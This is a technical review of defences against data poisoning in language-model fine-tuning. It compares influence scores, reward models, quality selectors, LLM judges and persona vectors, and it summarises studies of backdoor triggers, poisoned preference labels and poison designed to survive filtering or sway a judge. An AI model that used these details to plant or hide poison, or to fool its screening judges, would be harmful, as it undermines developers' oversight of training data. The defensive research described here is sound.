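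The defender also has to choose q. *f-INE* (2025) poisoned LIMA, a small instruction dataset, to make a model more negative about Joe Biden and about abortion, then ranked the training examples by their influence on test questions about those subjects. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 60% of the poisoned Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier influence method, and 20% for a random ranking. In the running example, a team with the same success would read 10,000 pairs to find about 150 poisoned ones, and would first have to suspect which politician the poison targeted.

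Li tries to avoid needing such knowledge. The method measures each training example's average influence on a set of test inputs, then reverses the meaning of those inputs, for instance by adding "Not:", and measures the influence again. A clean example's influence should change sign, while a poisoned example's should stay strong and keep the same sign, because the model responds to the trigger and ignores the rest of the input.

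The first version worked poorly. Li fine-tuned T5-small, a very small language model, on sentiment data in which the name "James Bond" triggered a positive label. With one way of reversing the inputs, the method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned. Li had picked the 100 test inputs with the most trigger words, which a defender who didn't know about the attack could not do.

The improved version uses six transformations, including negation, antonyms and paraphrase. Li tested two variants of it on 1,000 film-review sentiment examples, 3.3% of them poisoned. The first variant flagged the examples whose influence varied most across the transformations, with 100% recall and 66% precision. The second flagged only examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of transformation, with 91% recall and 100% precision, an F1 of 95.2%. The second variant's listed accuracy of 95.0% is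 inconsistent with those figures, which imply about 99.7%. When Li set the thresholds on two kinds of transformation and tested on the third, the average F1 was 86%. After Li removed the 50 examples flagged by the first variant and retrained the model, its share of positive answers returned to that of a clean model.

Li also poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so that DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B would answer "James Bond always wins" whenever the name appeared. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so those 15 were roughly a fifth of the poisoned examples. Li reports that removing the top 100 and retraining ended the behaviour completely, which is surprising because about 60 poisoned examples with an identical response remained. If that result holds up, a team may need to find only the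 most influential poisoned examples.

Memory limits ruled out the six-transformation version on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. A simple threshold on influence caught all the poisoned examples, with a precision of 5.9%. Flagging every example would have given the same recall and a precision of 5%, because 5% of the examples were poisoned.

Influence takes the most computation of the scores in this group. It requires the weights of a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data, gradients for every training example, and another set of measurements for each transformation. Li's 1,000 examples took up to four hours with T5-small on one A100 graphics processor. If time scales linearly with the number of examples, 50,000 pairs would take up to 200 hours on the same processor, and a model of ordinary size would take far longer.

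## How a reward model is used as an anomaly detector

Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, so its score reflects the quality of an answer, which perplexity filters and gradient scores don't measure. Scoring takes one forward pass per pair and doesn't require access to the model the team is fine-tuning, so the team can score all 50,000 pairs before training starts.

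### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a changed final layer, so that it produces a single number instead of a prediction of the next token. Call the prompt x, the chosen answer y₁ and the rejected answer y₂, and let r(x, y) be the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the two scores into the probability that a person prefers y₁:

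P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a deficit of 1 point gives 27%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average of

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

over all preference pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Some developers train on ratings instead, such as 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and penalise the squared difference between score and rating.

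### Four alarm rules

The simplest rule flags every pair that scores below a fixed value, such as −1. The team has to choose that value separately for each reward model, because the models don't share a scale. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), one measure of bias, in raw score points, averages 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another.

A threshold doesn't carry over between datasets either. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) set thresholds that kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses in one half of the HelpSteer dataset. For five of the six reward models, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2, the dataset's successor.

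A second rule uses the z-score, which measures how far a pair lies from the average of its dataset:

z = (score − dataset mean) ÷ dataset standard deviation

This leaves the order of the pairs, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but it makes thresholds easier to interpret. If clean scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of −2 flags about 2.3% of clean pairs, or 1,130 in the running example, and a threshold of −3 flags about 70.

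For preference data, the team can subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and flag small or negative gaps. A negative gap means that the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, as one would expect if an attacker had swapped the two, but honest labels often produce negative gaps too. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), a study from the data company Scale AI, reports that an open reward model agreed with 72.3% of human choices between two summaries. At that rate, flagging every negative gap would flag about 28% of honestly labelled pairs, or nearly 13,800 out of 49,750.

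The team should compute the gap with a model that has never seen the suspect data. Wu and colleagues trained two models on preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They measured a related gap, between the probabilities each model gave to the two answers in a pair. Before training, one model favoured the attacker's chosen answer in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs and the other in 1.3%. After training, the figures were 98.7% and 99.6%, so a gap measured then would have revealed almost none of the poisoned pairs.

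The fourth rule scores each pair with several reward models and flags the pairs on which they disagree most. Because the models use different scales, the team first converts each model's scores to z-scores. If three models give a pair z-scores of +1.1, +0.9 and −1.8, the low score may reflect a defect that the other two models did not detect.

But reward models also give different scores to the same clean answer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian and Kirk, 2025) compared how ten open reward models scored every possible one-token answer to questions about values, and found large differences even between models with similar training objectives. The rule also misses any poisoned answer that all the models score highly.

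### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Suppose that someone adds an amount c(x) to every score, where c depends on the prompt and not on which answer the model is scoring:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The gap between two answers to the same prompt is then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding an offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt x to a reward model's scores does not change the difference between the scores of two answers to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability, the loss and the accuracy on preference pairs therefore stay the same, so training does not favour the original scores over the shifted ones. A reward model could score every gardening answer 3 points higher and every coding answer 3 points lower without any change in its loss. A low-score alarm would then flag mostly coding answers, good and bad alike.

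Offsets don't affect the gap rule, because it uses the same difference as the loss. They do affect the other three rules. Even the disagreement rule is affected, because two reward models can rank the answers to every prompt identically and still have different offsets.

Such offsets are large in practice. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the share of score variation that lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, this share was 34% to 64% for six reward models, but about zero for human ratings of helpfulness. Three of the six models showed the effect even though they were trained on ratings, with a loss that penalises a wrong average for a prompt.

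The wording of the prompt is only one cause of this clustering. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because answers to the same prompt share a subject and vocabulary.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) isolates the prompt's effect on the reward score by scoring identical responses under two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail. Responses written for prompts about white people scored 0.331 points higher with their original prompt than with the version about Black people, while responses written for prompts about Black people gained only 0.153 points from their original prompt. An alarm threshold between two such scores would flag a prompt-response pair because of whom the prompt mentions.

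### Comparing with trusted answers to the same prompt

The remedy is to score several trusted answers to the same prompt and measure how far the suspect answer lies from them:

z for the prompt = (r(x, y) − mₓ) ÷ sₓ

Here mₓ and sₓ are the mean and standard deviation of the trusted answers' scores. An offset c(x) shifts r(x, y) and mₓ equally and leaves sₓ unchanged, so it cancels again.

Suppose the scores in the running example have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the team sets the alarm at −2. The figures in this table are invented.

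| Answer | Score | z within the dataset | Trusted answers (mean, deviation) | z for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude harmful answer | −3.0 | −3.3, flagged | 1.0, 0.8 | −5.0, flagged |
| Polished insecure code, defect lowers the score | 2.6 | +0.4, passes | 3.4, 0.3 | −2.7, flagged |
| Polished insecure code, defect has no effect on the score | 3.5 | +1.0, passes | 3.4, 0.3 | +0.3, passes |
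| Honest answer to a prompt with a low offset | −1.3 | −2.2, flagged | −1.0, 0.5 | −0.6, passes |

The crude answer is easy to catch by comparing its score with either the dataset's average or the scores of good answers to the same question. The insecure code in the second row scores above the dataset's average, so only the second comparison catches it. That comparison also avoids flagging the honest answer in the last row. But it doesn't catch the insecure code in the third row, because a reward model that fails to detect the missing safety check scores that code as high as the secure versions.

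A handful of trusted answers gives only a rough estimate of the deviation. If clean scores followed a bell curve and the team knew the true mean and deviation, about 0.4% of clean answers, or some 190 pairs in the running example, would score as low as the insecure code in the second row. If the team estimates both figures from five trusted answers, the share rises to about 3.6%, or nearly 1,800 pairs.

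Most prompts in a fine-tuning dataset have only one answer, so the team has to obtain trusted answers to compare it with. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used two open models to generate twelve answers per prompt. At that rate, 50,000 prompts would require 600,000 answers. The generated answers also have to be better than the attacker's on the point that matters. If they leave out the same safety check, they will score no higher than the poisoned answer.

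The two researchers found that using such answers to select good data made the selection worse. They kept the best 30% of HelpSteer responses by raw score, then repeated the selection after subtracting the average score of the generated answers. The second selection had lower human ratings with all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 4. Some prompts in the dataset had better answers than others, and the subtraction removed this information. The data contained no poison, but the result suggests using the comparison to flag suspicious examples and choosing the best data by other means.

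Developers can also train a reward model whose scores are more comparable across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory doesn't require both answers in a comparison to share a prompt. If annotators compare an answer to x₁ with an answer to x₂, the offsets c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel, so the training data can correct them. Annotators would then have to decide, for example, whether a gardening answer is better than a piece of code.

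Another option is to train the reward model on the average human rating for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without this target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with the target selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points higher, although it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly less accurately (75.3% against 76.1%). Benchmarks that only compare answers to the same prompt are therefore a poor guide to which reward model will best detect anomalies across a whole dataset.

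### Style and fluency

A defect may lower an answer's score, but a smooth style can raise it again. In *ReMoDetect* (2024), Lee, Tack and Shin found that reward models score human-written text below text from aligned models, which developers have trained to produce answers people like. They used an open reward model with 500 million parameters, without further training. On creative writing, its score separated GPT-4's texts from human ones with an AUROC of 0.928. Averaged over three kinds of text, the AUROC was 0.79, and a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts caught 16.7% of GPT-4's.

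The gap was narrower for biomedical text written by experts. It was wider for a 7-billion-parameter reward model than for a 2-billion-parameter one from the same family, so a larger reward model may make the problem worse.

The reward model's bias towards machine-written answers helps an attacker who uses a chat model to write insecure code, because it raises that code's score and lowers the score of an honest contributor's clumsy but correct answer. Well-written poisoned answers can even score among the highest, so an alarm that flags only low scores will miss them. If the trusted answers also come from a chat model, honest human answers will look suspicious by comparison. The team should therefore compare contributors' answers with trusted answers written by people wherever possible.

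Later work found more sensitivity to surface features. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) report in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* that changes such as extra length, capital letters and misspellings made reward models pick the wrong answer more often. Retraining a model on examples of its own mistakes reduced this effect on average and preserved accuracy on ordinary pairs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that rewording two answers without changing their meaning can reverse a reward model's preference. The affected models included two from the Skywork series, which ranks near the top of benchmarks, and one with special safety training.

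A reward model can also fail to flag poisoned data when there is good reason to expect a low score. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image generators, the researchers expected a clean reward model to give poisoned images low scores, but z-score alarms caught at most 8.6% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Unfamiliar domains

A reward model learns its preferences from certain kinds of text and may judge other kinds badly. LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model that was 72.3% accurate on English summaries by translating the prompts and summaries into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were, and 64.4% when both were. Guessing would be 50% accurate, so translating both removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

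A second test used summaries in which random words had been inserted, deleted and replaced. After a few changes, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, which also fell after many changes. Scores for material that differs moderately from the training data may therefore be the most misleading, because they are less accurate but look just as decisive.

The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores themselves. They used an energy score, which is high when both answers get low rewards:

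energy = −ln(e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂))

The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.77, depending on what was translated. Catching 95% of the translated examples meant wrongly flagging 60% to 72% of the English ones. The energy score has the same weakness as the low-score rule, because adding c(x) to both rewards changes the energy score by −c(x).

The study covers one small reward model from 2023, so its figures are only a rough guide for newer models. Translating a summary is also a different change from moving to specialist code, but the same problem could arise with pairs about a little-used payment library. A low score there may mean only that the reward model was trained on little such code, and a high score is weak evidence that the code is safe.

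### Triggers that look harmless

A reward model scores one prompt-answer pair at a time, while a backdoor is a pattern across many pairs. In the code backdoor of Bowen and colleagues, the trigger is a mention of 2025 in the prompt. The mention is harmless in itself, so a clean reward model is unlikely to lower the score because of it. A low score would have to come from the vulnerable code in the answer. *GREAT* (2025) lists earlier attacks whose triggers ranged from rare tokens to ordinary phrases, sentence structures and writing styles.

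Sometimes the answer looks harmless too. Each refusal that Wu and colleagues planted in their FalseReject dataset may look like reasonable caution on its own, so a reward model that favours caution could score it highly.

The team can look for defects too small to stand out in any single pair by averaging the prompt-relative z-scores of all pairs that share a phrase or topic. If a defect lowers each score by 0.3 standard deviations, the average of 250 such pairs would lie about 4.7 standard errors below normal, which is far enough to notice even among thousands of phrases. This works only if the phrase is on the team's list and the reward model reacts to the defect at least slightly.

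### Reward models trained on poisoned preferences

An attacker with access to the preference data can disable the detector. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels manipulated a model, and others in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a backdoor through DPO. In a dataset of 50,000 preference pairs, that would be 150 and 250 pairs.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes preference data that trains a reward model to favour compliance with harmful requests when a trigger is present. If the same trigger appears in the fine-tuning data, this reward model will give high scores to the pairs it should flag. It can still score other pairs normally, so testing it on a trusted reference set without the trigger would not reveal the fault.

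*Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines a reward model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on 10% poisoned examples. Adding one trigger word to a prompt could reverse the model's preference. To detect these reversals, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once. On preference pairs about harmlessness, a classifier using these features distinguished pairs with the trigger from ordinary pairs with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 54.3% for one using the raw activations. When the researchers suppressed the features that the trigger had increased most, the model returned to the correct preference in 95.1% of pairs with the trigger. Both methods relied on examples containing the trigger, which a team that suspects an unknown backdoor does not have.

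Using several reward models helps only if their training data is independent. At least four of the open reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list had HelpSteer2 in their training data. Poison in that dataset could have affected all four, and their agreement about a poisoned pair would then be weak evidence. A team that trains its own reward model should get its preference data from different contributors than those who supplied the data it wants to screen, and keep a provenance record for both datasets.

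*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to correct some errors in preference data. Each answer has a good-or-bad label instead of being part of a preference pair. The method uses the trusted set to estimate the chance that each label is wrong, and adjusts the training loss accordingly. If the estimates are right, the adjusted loss equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. The method is meant for honest mistakes and disagreements. If an attacker poisons a rare topic that the trusted set doesn't cover, the method has little to estimate from.

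Fixed rules can replace the learned score for some tasks. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* notes that training with rule-based rewards gives an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. A team that screens code can run tests and a security scanner on each answer, but a web form that lacks a safety check will pass unless a rule covers that check.

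## Whether reward and quality scores catch harmful examples that look good

A reward model will probably give a low score to an answer that explains how to commit a crime, because many reward models learn from comparisons in which people marked such answers down. A low score is much less certain for insecure code that works. Most of the relevant experiments used unpoisoned data, and the clearest direct test of reward scores used images instead of text.

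### Discarding the lowest scores

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, studied how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Meta's Llama-3, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen2). Their four datasets covered medicine, Singapore, Python programming, and science and mathematics, with about 18,600 to 26,400 examples each. They gave every fine-tuned model 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 with jailbreak attacks (wordings designed to get past safety training). The jailbreak rate is the share of answers that a judge model rated unsafe.

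The researchers scored the medical data with five open reward models: URM, QRM, InternLM2 and two from the Skywork series. For each reward model, they fine-tuned Llama-3 once on the 4,000 highest-scored examples and once on the 4,000 lowest-scored. With all five, the highest-scored examples produced the safer model. So a reward score can carry some information about how an example will affect a model's safety, even when the example contains nothing harmful.

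This is the best evidence in favour of reward scores, but it compares the top and bottom 15% of a dataset. A score that separates those groups can still fail to pick out 250 pairs among 50,000. The five reward models also selected different examples, and the models trained on those selections differed in safety. A team would have to fine-tune and test a model to learn which reward model's selection was good.

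*SAFER* tests whether removing low-scoring pairs improves preference data. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety preference pairs. They then removed between 2% and 10% of the pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. They compared three ways of choosing which pairs to remove, including choosing at random and choosing those with the smallest reward gaps.

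The remaining method used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. If a⁺ is a feature's total activation on chosen answers, a⁻ its total on rejected answers and C the average total across features, then

contrast = (a⁺ − a⁻) ÷ (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

GPT-4o rated the features with the strongest contrast for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. For each answer, they added up the features linked to safe behaviour, subtracted those linked to unsafe behaviour and divided by the answer's length in tokens. They scored each pair by subtracting the rejected answer's result from the chosen answer's, then removed the pairs with the lowest scores.

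The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher. The figures for cleaned data are averages over the five removal rates.

| Reward model | No removal | Random removal | Smallest reward gaps removed | Lowest feature scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 92.30% | 92.33% | 92.57% | 93.48% |
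| 3 billion parameters | 94.86% | 94.48% | 94.74% | 95.83% |

Removing the pairs with the smallest reward gaps was only about 0.25 percentage points better than removing pairs at random. The feature method gained about one point over no removal, but it requires first training an autoencoder on 100 million tokens of general text and then on safety data. *SAFER* also gives two conflicting results per model for the feature method when 8% of pairs are removed, 93.38% and 92.86% for the smaller model and 95.95% and 94.83% for the larger one. If the lower figures are correct, the feature method did no better than the reward gap at that rate.

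The data contained no planted poison, so these gains came from removing ordinary labelling errors. Deliberate errors can do far more damage. The smaller model's accuracy was 92.84% when the researchers flipped 5% of the labels at random, but 71.76% when they chose the 5% by feature score. Success against random errors therefore doesn't show that a cleaning method works against deliberate ones.

Flipped labels of this kind should be among the easier poisons to find with a scoring model that was not trained on them, because the flip turns one of the highest feature scores into one of the lowest.

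### Changes in format and wording

Li and colleagues (2025) also found changes that affected safety without a matching change in reward scores. They had a language model rewrite the medical, Python and science answers as itemised Markdown lists without changing the meaning. Across the three datasets, three chat models and two sets of harmful questions, the jailbreak rate fell in 17 of 18 comparisons. On questions with jailbreak attacks, the rate for Llama-3 tuned on the medical data fell from 95.82% to 70.28%, compared with 36.70% before any fine-tuning.

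If reward scores reflected an example's effect on safety, the rewritten answers should have scored higher. The table shows how often they did.

| | Medicine | Python | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 jailbreak rate under attack, original answers | 95.82% | 73.38% | 57.32% |
| Llama-3 jailbreak rate under attack, rewritten answers | 70.28% | 36.68% | 32.16% |
| Rewritten answers scored higher by Skywork (Gemma) | 40% | 19% | 48% |
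| Rewritten answers scored higher by Skywork (Llama) | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Rewritten answers scored higher by URM | 14% | 8% | 36% |
| Rewritten answers scored higher by QRM | 22% | 12% | 54% |
| Rewritten answers scored higher by InternLM2 | 92% | 97% | 49% |

URM lowered its score for 85.84% of the medical answers, while InternLM2 raised its score for 92.45% of them. A team using URM to choose between the two versions would mostly have kept the one that made Llama-3 easier to jailbreak. Benchmark rank would not have helped the team choose a better reward model, because in January 2025 InternLM2 was 34th on RewardBench and the other four reward models were in the top twelve.

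InternLM2 may have done better only because it gives lists higher scores. When the researchers stripped the formatting from the Singapore answers, InternLM2's score fell for 97.78% of them, even though the jailbreak rates under attack changed by less than five percentage points. On the science data, where the rewriting did improve safety, its score rose for only about half of the answers.

The experiment by Li and colleagues supports the conclusion that a team cannot infer an example's effect on safety from its reward score. Their broader conclusion, that reward models are unreliable judges of which answers people prefer, is too strong, because a reward model rates an answer and not the effect of training on it. The rewriting model may also have left out useful details, in which case a lower score was correct.

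Other details had even larger effects. GPT-4 had written the Singapore answers, and thousands of them contained phrases such as "as an AI". Removing these phrases from the unformatted answers raised Llama-3's jailbreak rate under attack from 33.54% to 90.44%. Many readers would consider the shorter answers an improvement. Every instruction in the medical data included a line directing the model to act as a medical professional, and removing it cut the jailbreak rate from 95.82% to 77.30%.

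None of the examples in these experiments was poisoned, so the results are indirect evidence about poisoning. They make it plausible that an attacker's examples could score well and still do harm, but they don't measure how often reward models would miss such examples. The researchers used only English data and trained only with LoRA, so results could differ for other languages or full-parameter training.

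### Openly harmful and harmless-looking examples

Many teams rank their training data with a quality selector and keep only the best examples. Unlike a reward model, a selector may rate writing quality or educational value, for instance, without having learned from anyone's choice between two answers. Tests of selectors are still useful here because they also concern harmful data that looks good.

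Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied reformatting, tested several data selectors in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*. The main one was DataMan, a small language model that rates texts. Openly harmful examples clustered at low scores, but harmless-looking examples that weaken safety overlapped with clean data at higher scores.

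The harmless-looking examples were ordinary pairs from Dolly, a dataset that people wrote for the data company Databricks. The researchers picked them with two existing methods, Bi-Anchor and Self-Inf-N, which look for harmless pairs that weaken a model's refusals when it trains on them. Since nobody wrote these pairs as an attack, it is unsurprising that a quality score cannot separate them from clean data. An attacker could still submit similar pairs.

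In each test, the group mixed 100 suspect examples with 1,900 clean ones and discarded the lowest-scoring part. The table shows how many suspect examples remained in the tests that used the sets chosen for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Share of the mix discarded | Openly harmful examples left | Bi-Anchor examples left | Self-Inf-N examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 95 | 98 |
| 30% | 6 | 88 | 83 |
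| 50% | 6 | 88 | 83 |
| 70% | 6 | 88 | 83 |
| 90% | 0 | 32 | 39 |

Discarding the lowest-scoring 10%, or 200 examples, removed 70 of the 100 openly harmful examples and 130 clean ones, a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 6.8%. At the same rates, the team in the running example would catch 175 of its 250 poisoned pairs and lose about 3,400 clean pairs. The same cut removed only five of the Bi-Anchor examples and two of the Self-Inf-N examples, while random deletion would have removed about ten of each.

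Stricter selection increased the share of harmful examples. After the selector had discarded 70% of the data, 88 of the remaining 600 examples came from the Bi-Anchor set. That set's share had risen from 5% to almost 15%, because the selector discarded a much larger proportion of the clean examples. The same could happen to a team that keeps only its best data.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The counts do not change between 30% and 70%, which suggests many examples had the same rating and the result depended on how the software broke ties. With two other selectors, QuRater and DEITA, stricter selection removed harmless-looking examples much faster. The Self-Inf-N set chosen for Qwen2 was also easier to filter, with 58 examples left after the mildest cut and 12 after the strictest. Results for openly harmful data also varied, and on one dataset a selector called Superfiltering removed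 clean examples faster than harmful ones.

To test whether the surviving examples did damage, the group fine-tuned models and had GPT-4o-mini rate their answers to 330 harmful prompts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.13 before fine-tuning. Training it solely on 100 harmless-looking examples raised the average to 3.08 with the Bi-Anchor set and 3.46 with the Self-Inf-N set. Training on high-quality examples that had survived selection also weakened the model's safety.

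The same examples had much less effect when mixed with clean data. Llama-2 averaged 2.35 and 2.51 with the two sets in the unfiltered mix, against 2.25 after training on clean data alone. After the strictest selection, the averages were 1.89 and 2.05, against 1.65 for clean data. For Llama-3 and Qwen2, the results differed from those of clean training by at most about 0.2 points, sometimes in the safer direction. The experiment shows that high quality does not guarantee safety, but in a realistic mix these examples added little to the damage that ordinary fine-tuning already does.

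A deliberate attacker can do better. Li and colleagues (2026) found that most examples optimised to survive selection did survive. When DataMan discarded 90% of the data, it kept over 90% of the most effective set.

For openly harmful text, a moderation model works better than a quality selector. LlamaGuard, a model from Meta that labels content as safe or unsafe, flagged 87 of the 100 openly harmful examples and none of the 200 harmless-looking ones. Those 200 are ordinary human-written pairs, so this also suggests that LlamaGuard raises few false alarms on such data.

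Reward models can also recognise openly harmful text. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) used a reward model trained on clean data to rate the harmfulness of poisoned models' answers to 200 prompts, and the ratings were consistent with GPT-4's. The test covered the models' answers after training, not the training data, but it supports using low reward scores to flag crudely poisoned examples.

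### Deliberately poisoned preference pairs

*The Alignment Illusion* tests whether reward scores catch poisoned examples that look good. The attack makes an image generator add a chosen feature, such as eyeglasses, when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a mention of an old person. In each poisoned preference pair, the preferred image looks normal and matches its prompt, but its internal representation resembles those of images with the chosen feature. The researchers expected low rewards because the prompt does not ask for that feature.

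Researchers compared two reward detectors with four detectors that look for outliers among image embeddings. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the average, allowing for how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and treats an example as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

| Value scored | Method | AUROC | Poison caught at 1% false positives | Poison caught at 5% false positives |
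|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the preferred image | z-score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Reward gap within the pair | z-score | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Embedding of the preferred image | Mahalanobis | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Embedding of the preferred image | Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the two embeddings | Mahalanobis | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two embeddings | Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

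If the reward score worked equally well in the running example, it would catch about 22 of the 250 poisoned pairs at a false positive rate of 5%, and it would also flag almost 2,500 clean ones. Flagging 5% of pairs at random would catch about 12. The reward gap would catch only about 11, even though it has the higher AUROC of the two reward detectors. Flagging unusually high rewards as well as low ones did not help, because few poisoned images had very high rewards.

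Mahalanobis distance on the preferred image did best, but this may be partly because it detected the style of one image generator. The poisoned images all came from Flux.1, while the clean images came from 18 generators. Both Isolation Forest detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, as did the perplexity and loss filters that Wu and colleagues tested on text.

Human annotators did no better than the detectors at spotting poisoned pairs. In a blind study of 120 such pairs, each judged by three annotators, they preferred the poisoned image in 91.67% of pairs and flagged only one pair as anomalous. The preference labels therefore usually matched what people preferred. This helps explain why the reward gap failed, since it is better suited to detecting swapped labels.

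The comparison with text has limits because an attacker can alter an image in ways that people cannot see, whereas a careful reader can see every changed word in a text. Poisoned text may therefore be easier to catch. But an attacker who wants insecure code does not need invisible changes, because the defect can be something missing from the answer.

A limited search found no published test of reward scores on poisoned text examples. One may exist, since *The Alignment Illusion* takes its z-score rule from earlier work on poisoned feedback for language models. The available evidence concerns damage to the reward model itself. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) reports that reward models kept their accuracy on clean text even when 10% of their training examples were poisoned, and that 0.5% was enough to break models of every size tested.

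The missing experiment would be simple to run. A researcher could mix 250 working but vulnerable answers into 49,750 carefully checked pairs, score them all with several clean reward models, and report the share of vulnerable answers each model catches at a 1% false positive rate. Scoring secure answers to the same prompts would show whether leaving out a security check lowers the score. Fine-tuning a model on the data left after filtering would show whether enough poison remained to plant the behaviour.

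### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model that a team instructs to rate or label each example. A reward model scores every answer by the same general standard, but a judge can be told to look for a specific problem, such as web forms that accept unchecked input. It can also give a reason for its rating, which helps a human reviewer. But the team has to think of the right instruction, and a judge told only to rate quality may behave much like a quality selector.

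Judges catch many ordinary defects. In *DKL* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness. The researchers discarded every pair rated below 10, which removed about 71% of the ill-formed pairs that people had identified. The filter also shrank one dataset by 26% and the other by 32%. At those rates, the running example would lose 13,000 to 16,000 pairs, most of them clean.

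How well these defences catch deliberate poison depends on how visible it is. Furukawa and Oprea asked a judge to rate quality, and it caught 4.1% of their on-topic poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, an LLM judge and a check for unusual word frequencies stopped standard poisoning attacks, but none of 11 data-level defences reliably removed another kind of poison.

For insecure code, a judge trained on security flaws may work better than a general one. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists LLMVulExp, a system that finds vulnerable code with an F1 of about 90%. If precision and recall were both 90% and half of the test code was vulnerable, the false positive rate would be 10%. On 50,000 pairs of code, such a judge would catch 225 of the 250 poisoned pairs and flag nearly 5,000 unpoisoned ones. Some of those unpoisoned pairs might contain accidental flaws that the team would want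 to fix anyway.

Judges' scores also vary more than those of reward models. Li and colleagues (2025) left judges out of their tests because a judge's score for the same example can change with the wording of the instruction, the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Li and colleagues (2026) had five judge models rate the same 330 answers for harmfulness, and the judges' average ratings ranged from 3.17 to 3.58 on a five-point scale. A threshold set with one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

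An attacker can also try to influence the judge through the text they supply, which the judge has to read. The survey lists such manipulation among the known weaknesses of LLM judges, along with systematic bias and contaminated data. The judge should therefore not be able to approve data or change files, and a favourable rating should not exempt a pair from other checks.

### Scores from a model's internals

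Researchers at Anthropic developed persona vectors, which link a character trait to a direction in a model's internal representation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that a program can extract the direction for a trait from a plain description of it, and lists data screening among the uses. If h is the model's representation of a training answer and v is the trait's direction, as a vector of length 1, a simple score is

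trait score = h · v

A high score suggests that training on the answer would push the model towards the trait. Subtracting the score of a trusted answer to the same prompt would remove differences that come from the prompt, as it does for reward scores.

Such a score tracks the effect of training more closely than a quality rating does, so it could in principle flag a polished answer that a reward model rates highly. But the team has to name the trait in advance. Flattery or hostility towards one politician is easy to describe. A vector for "malice" or "carelessness" might not detect answers that leave out a security check when the prompt mentions 2025, because that behaviour is not a character trait.

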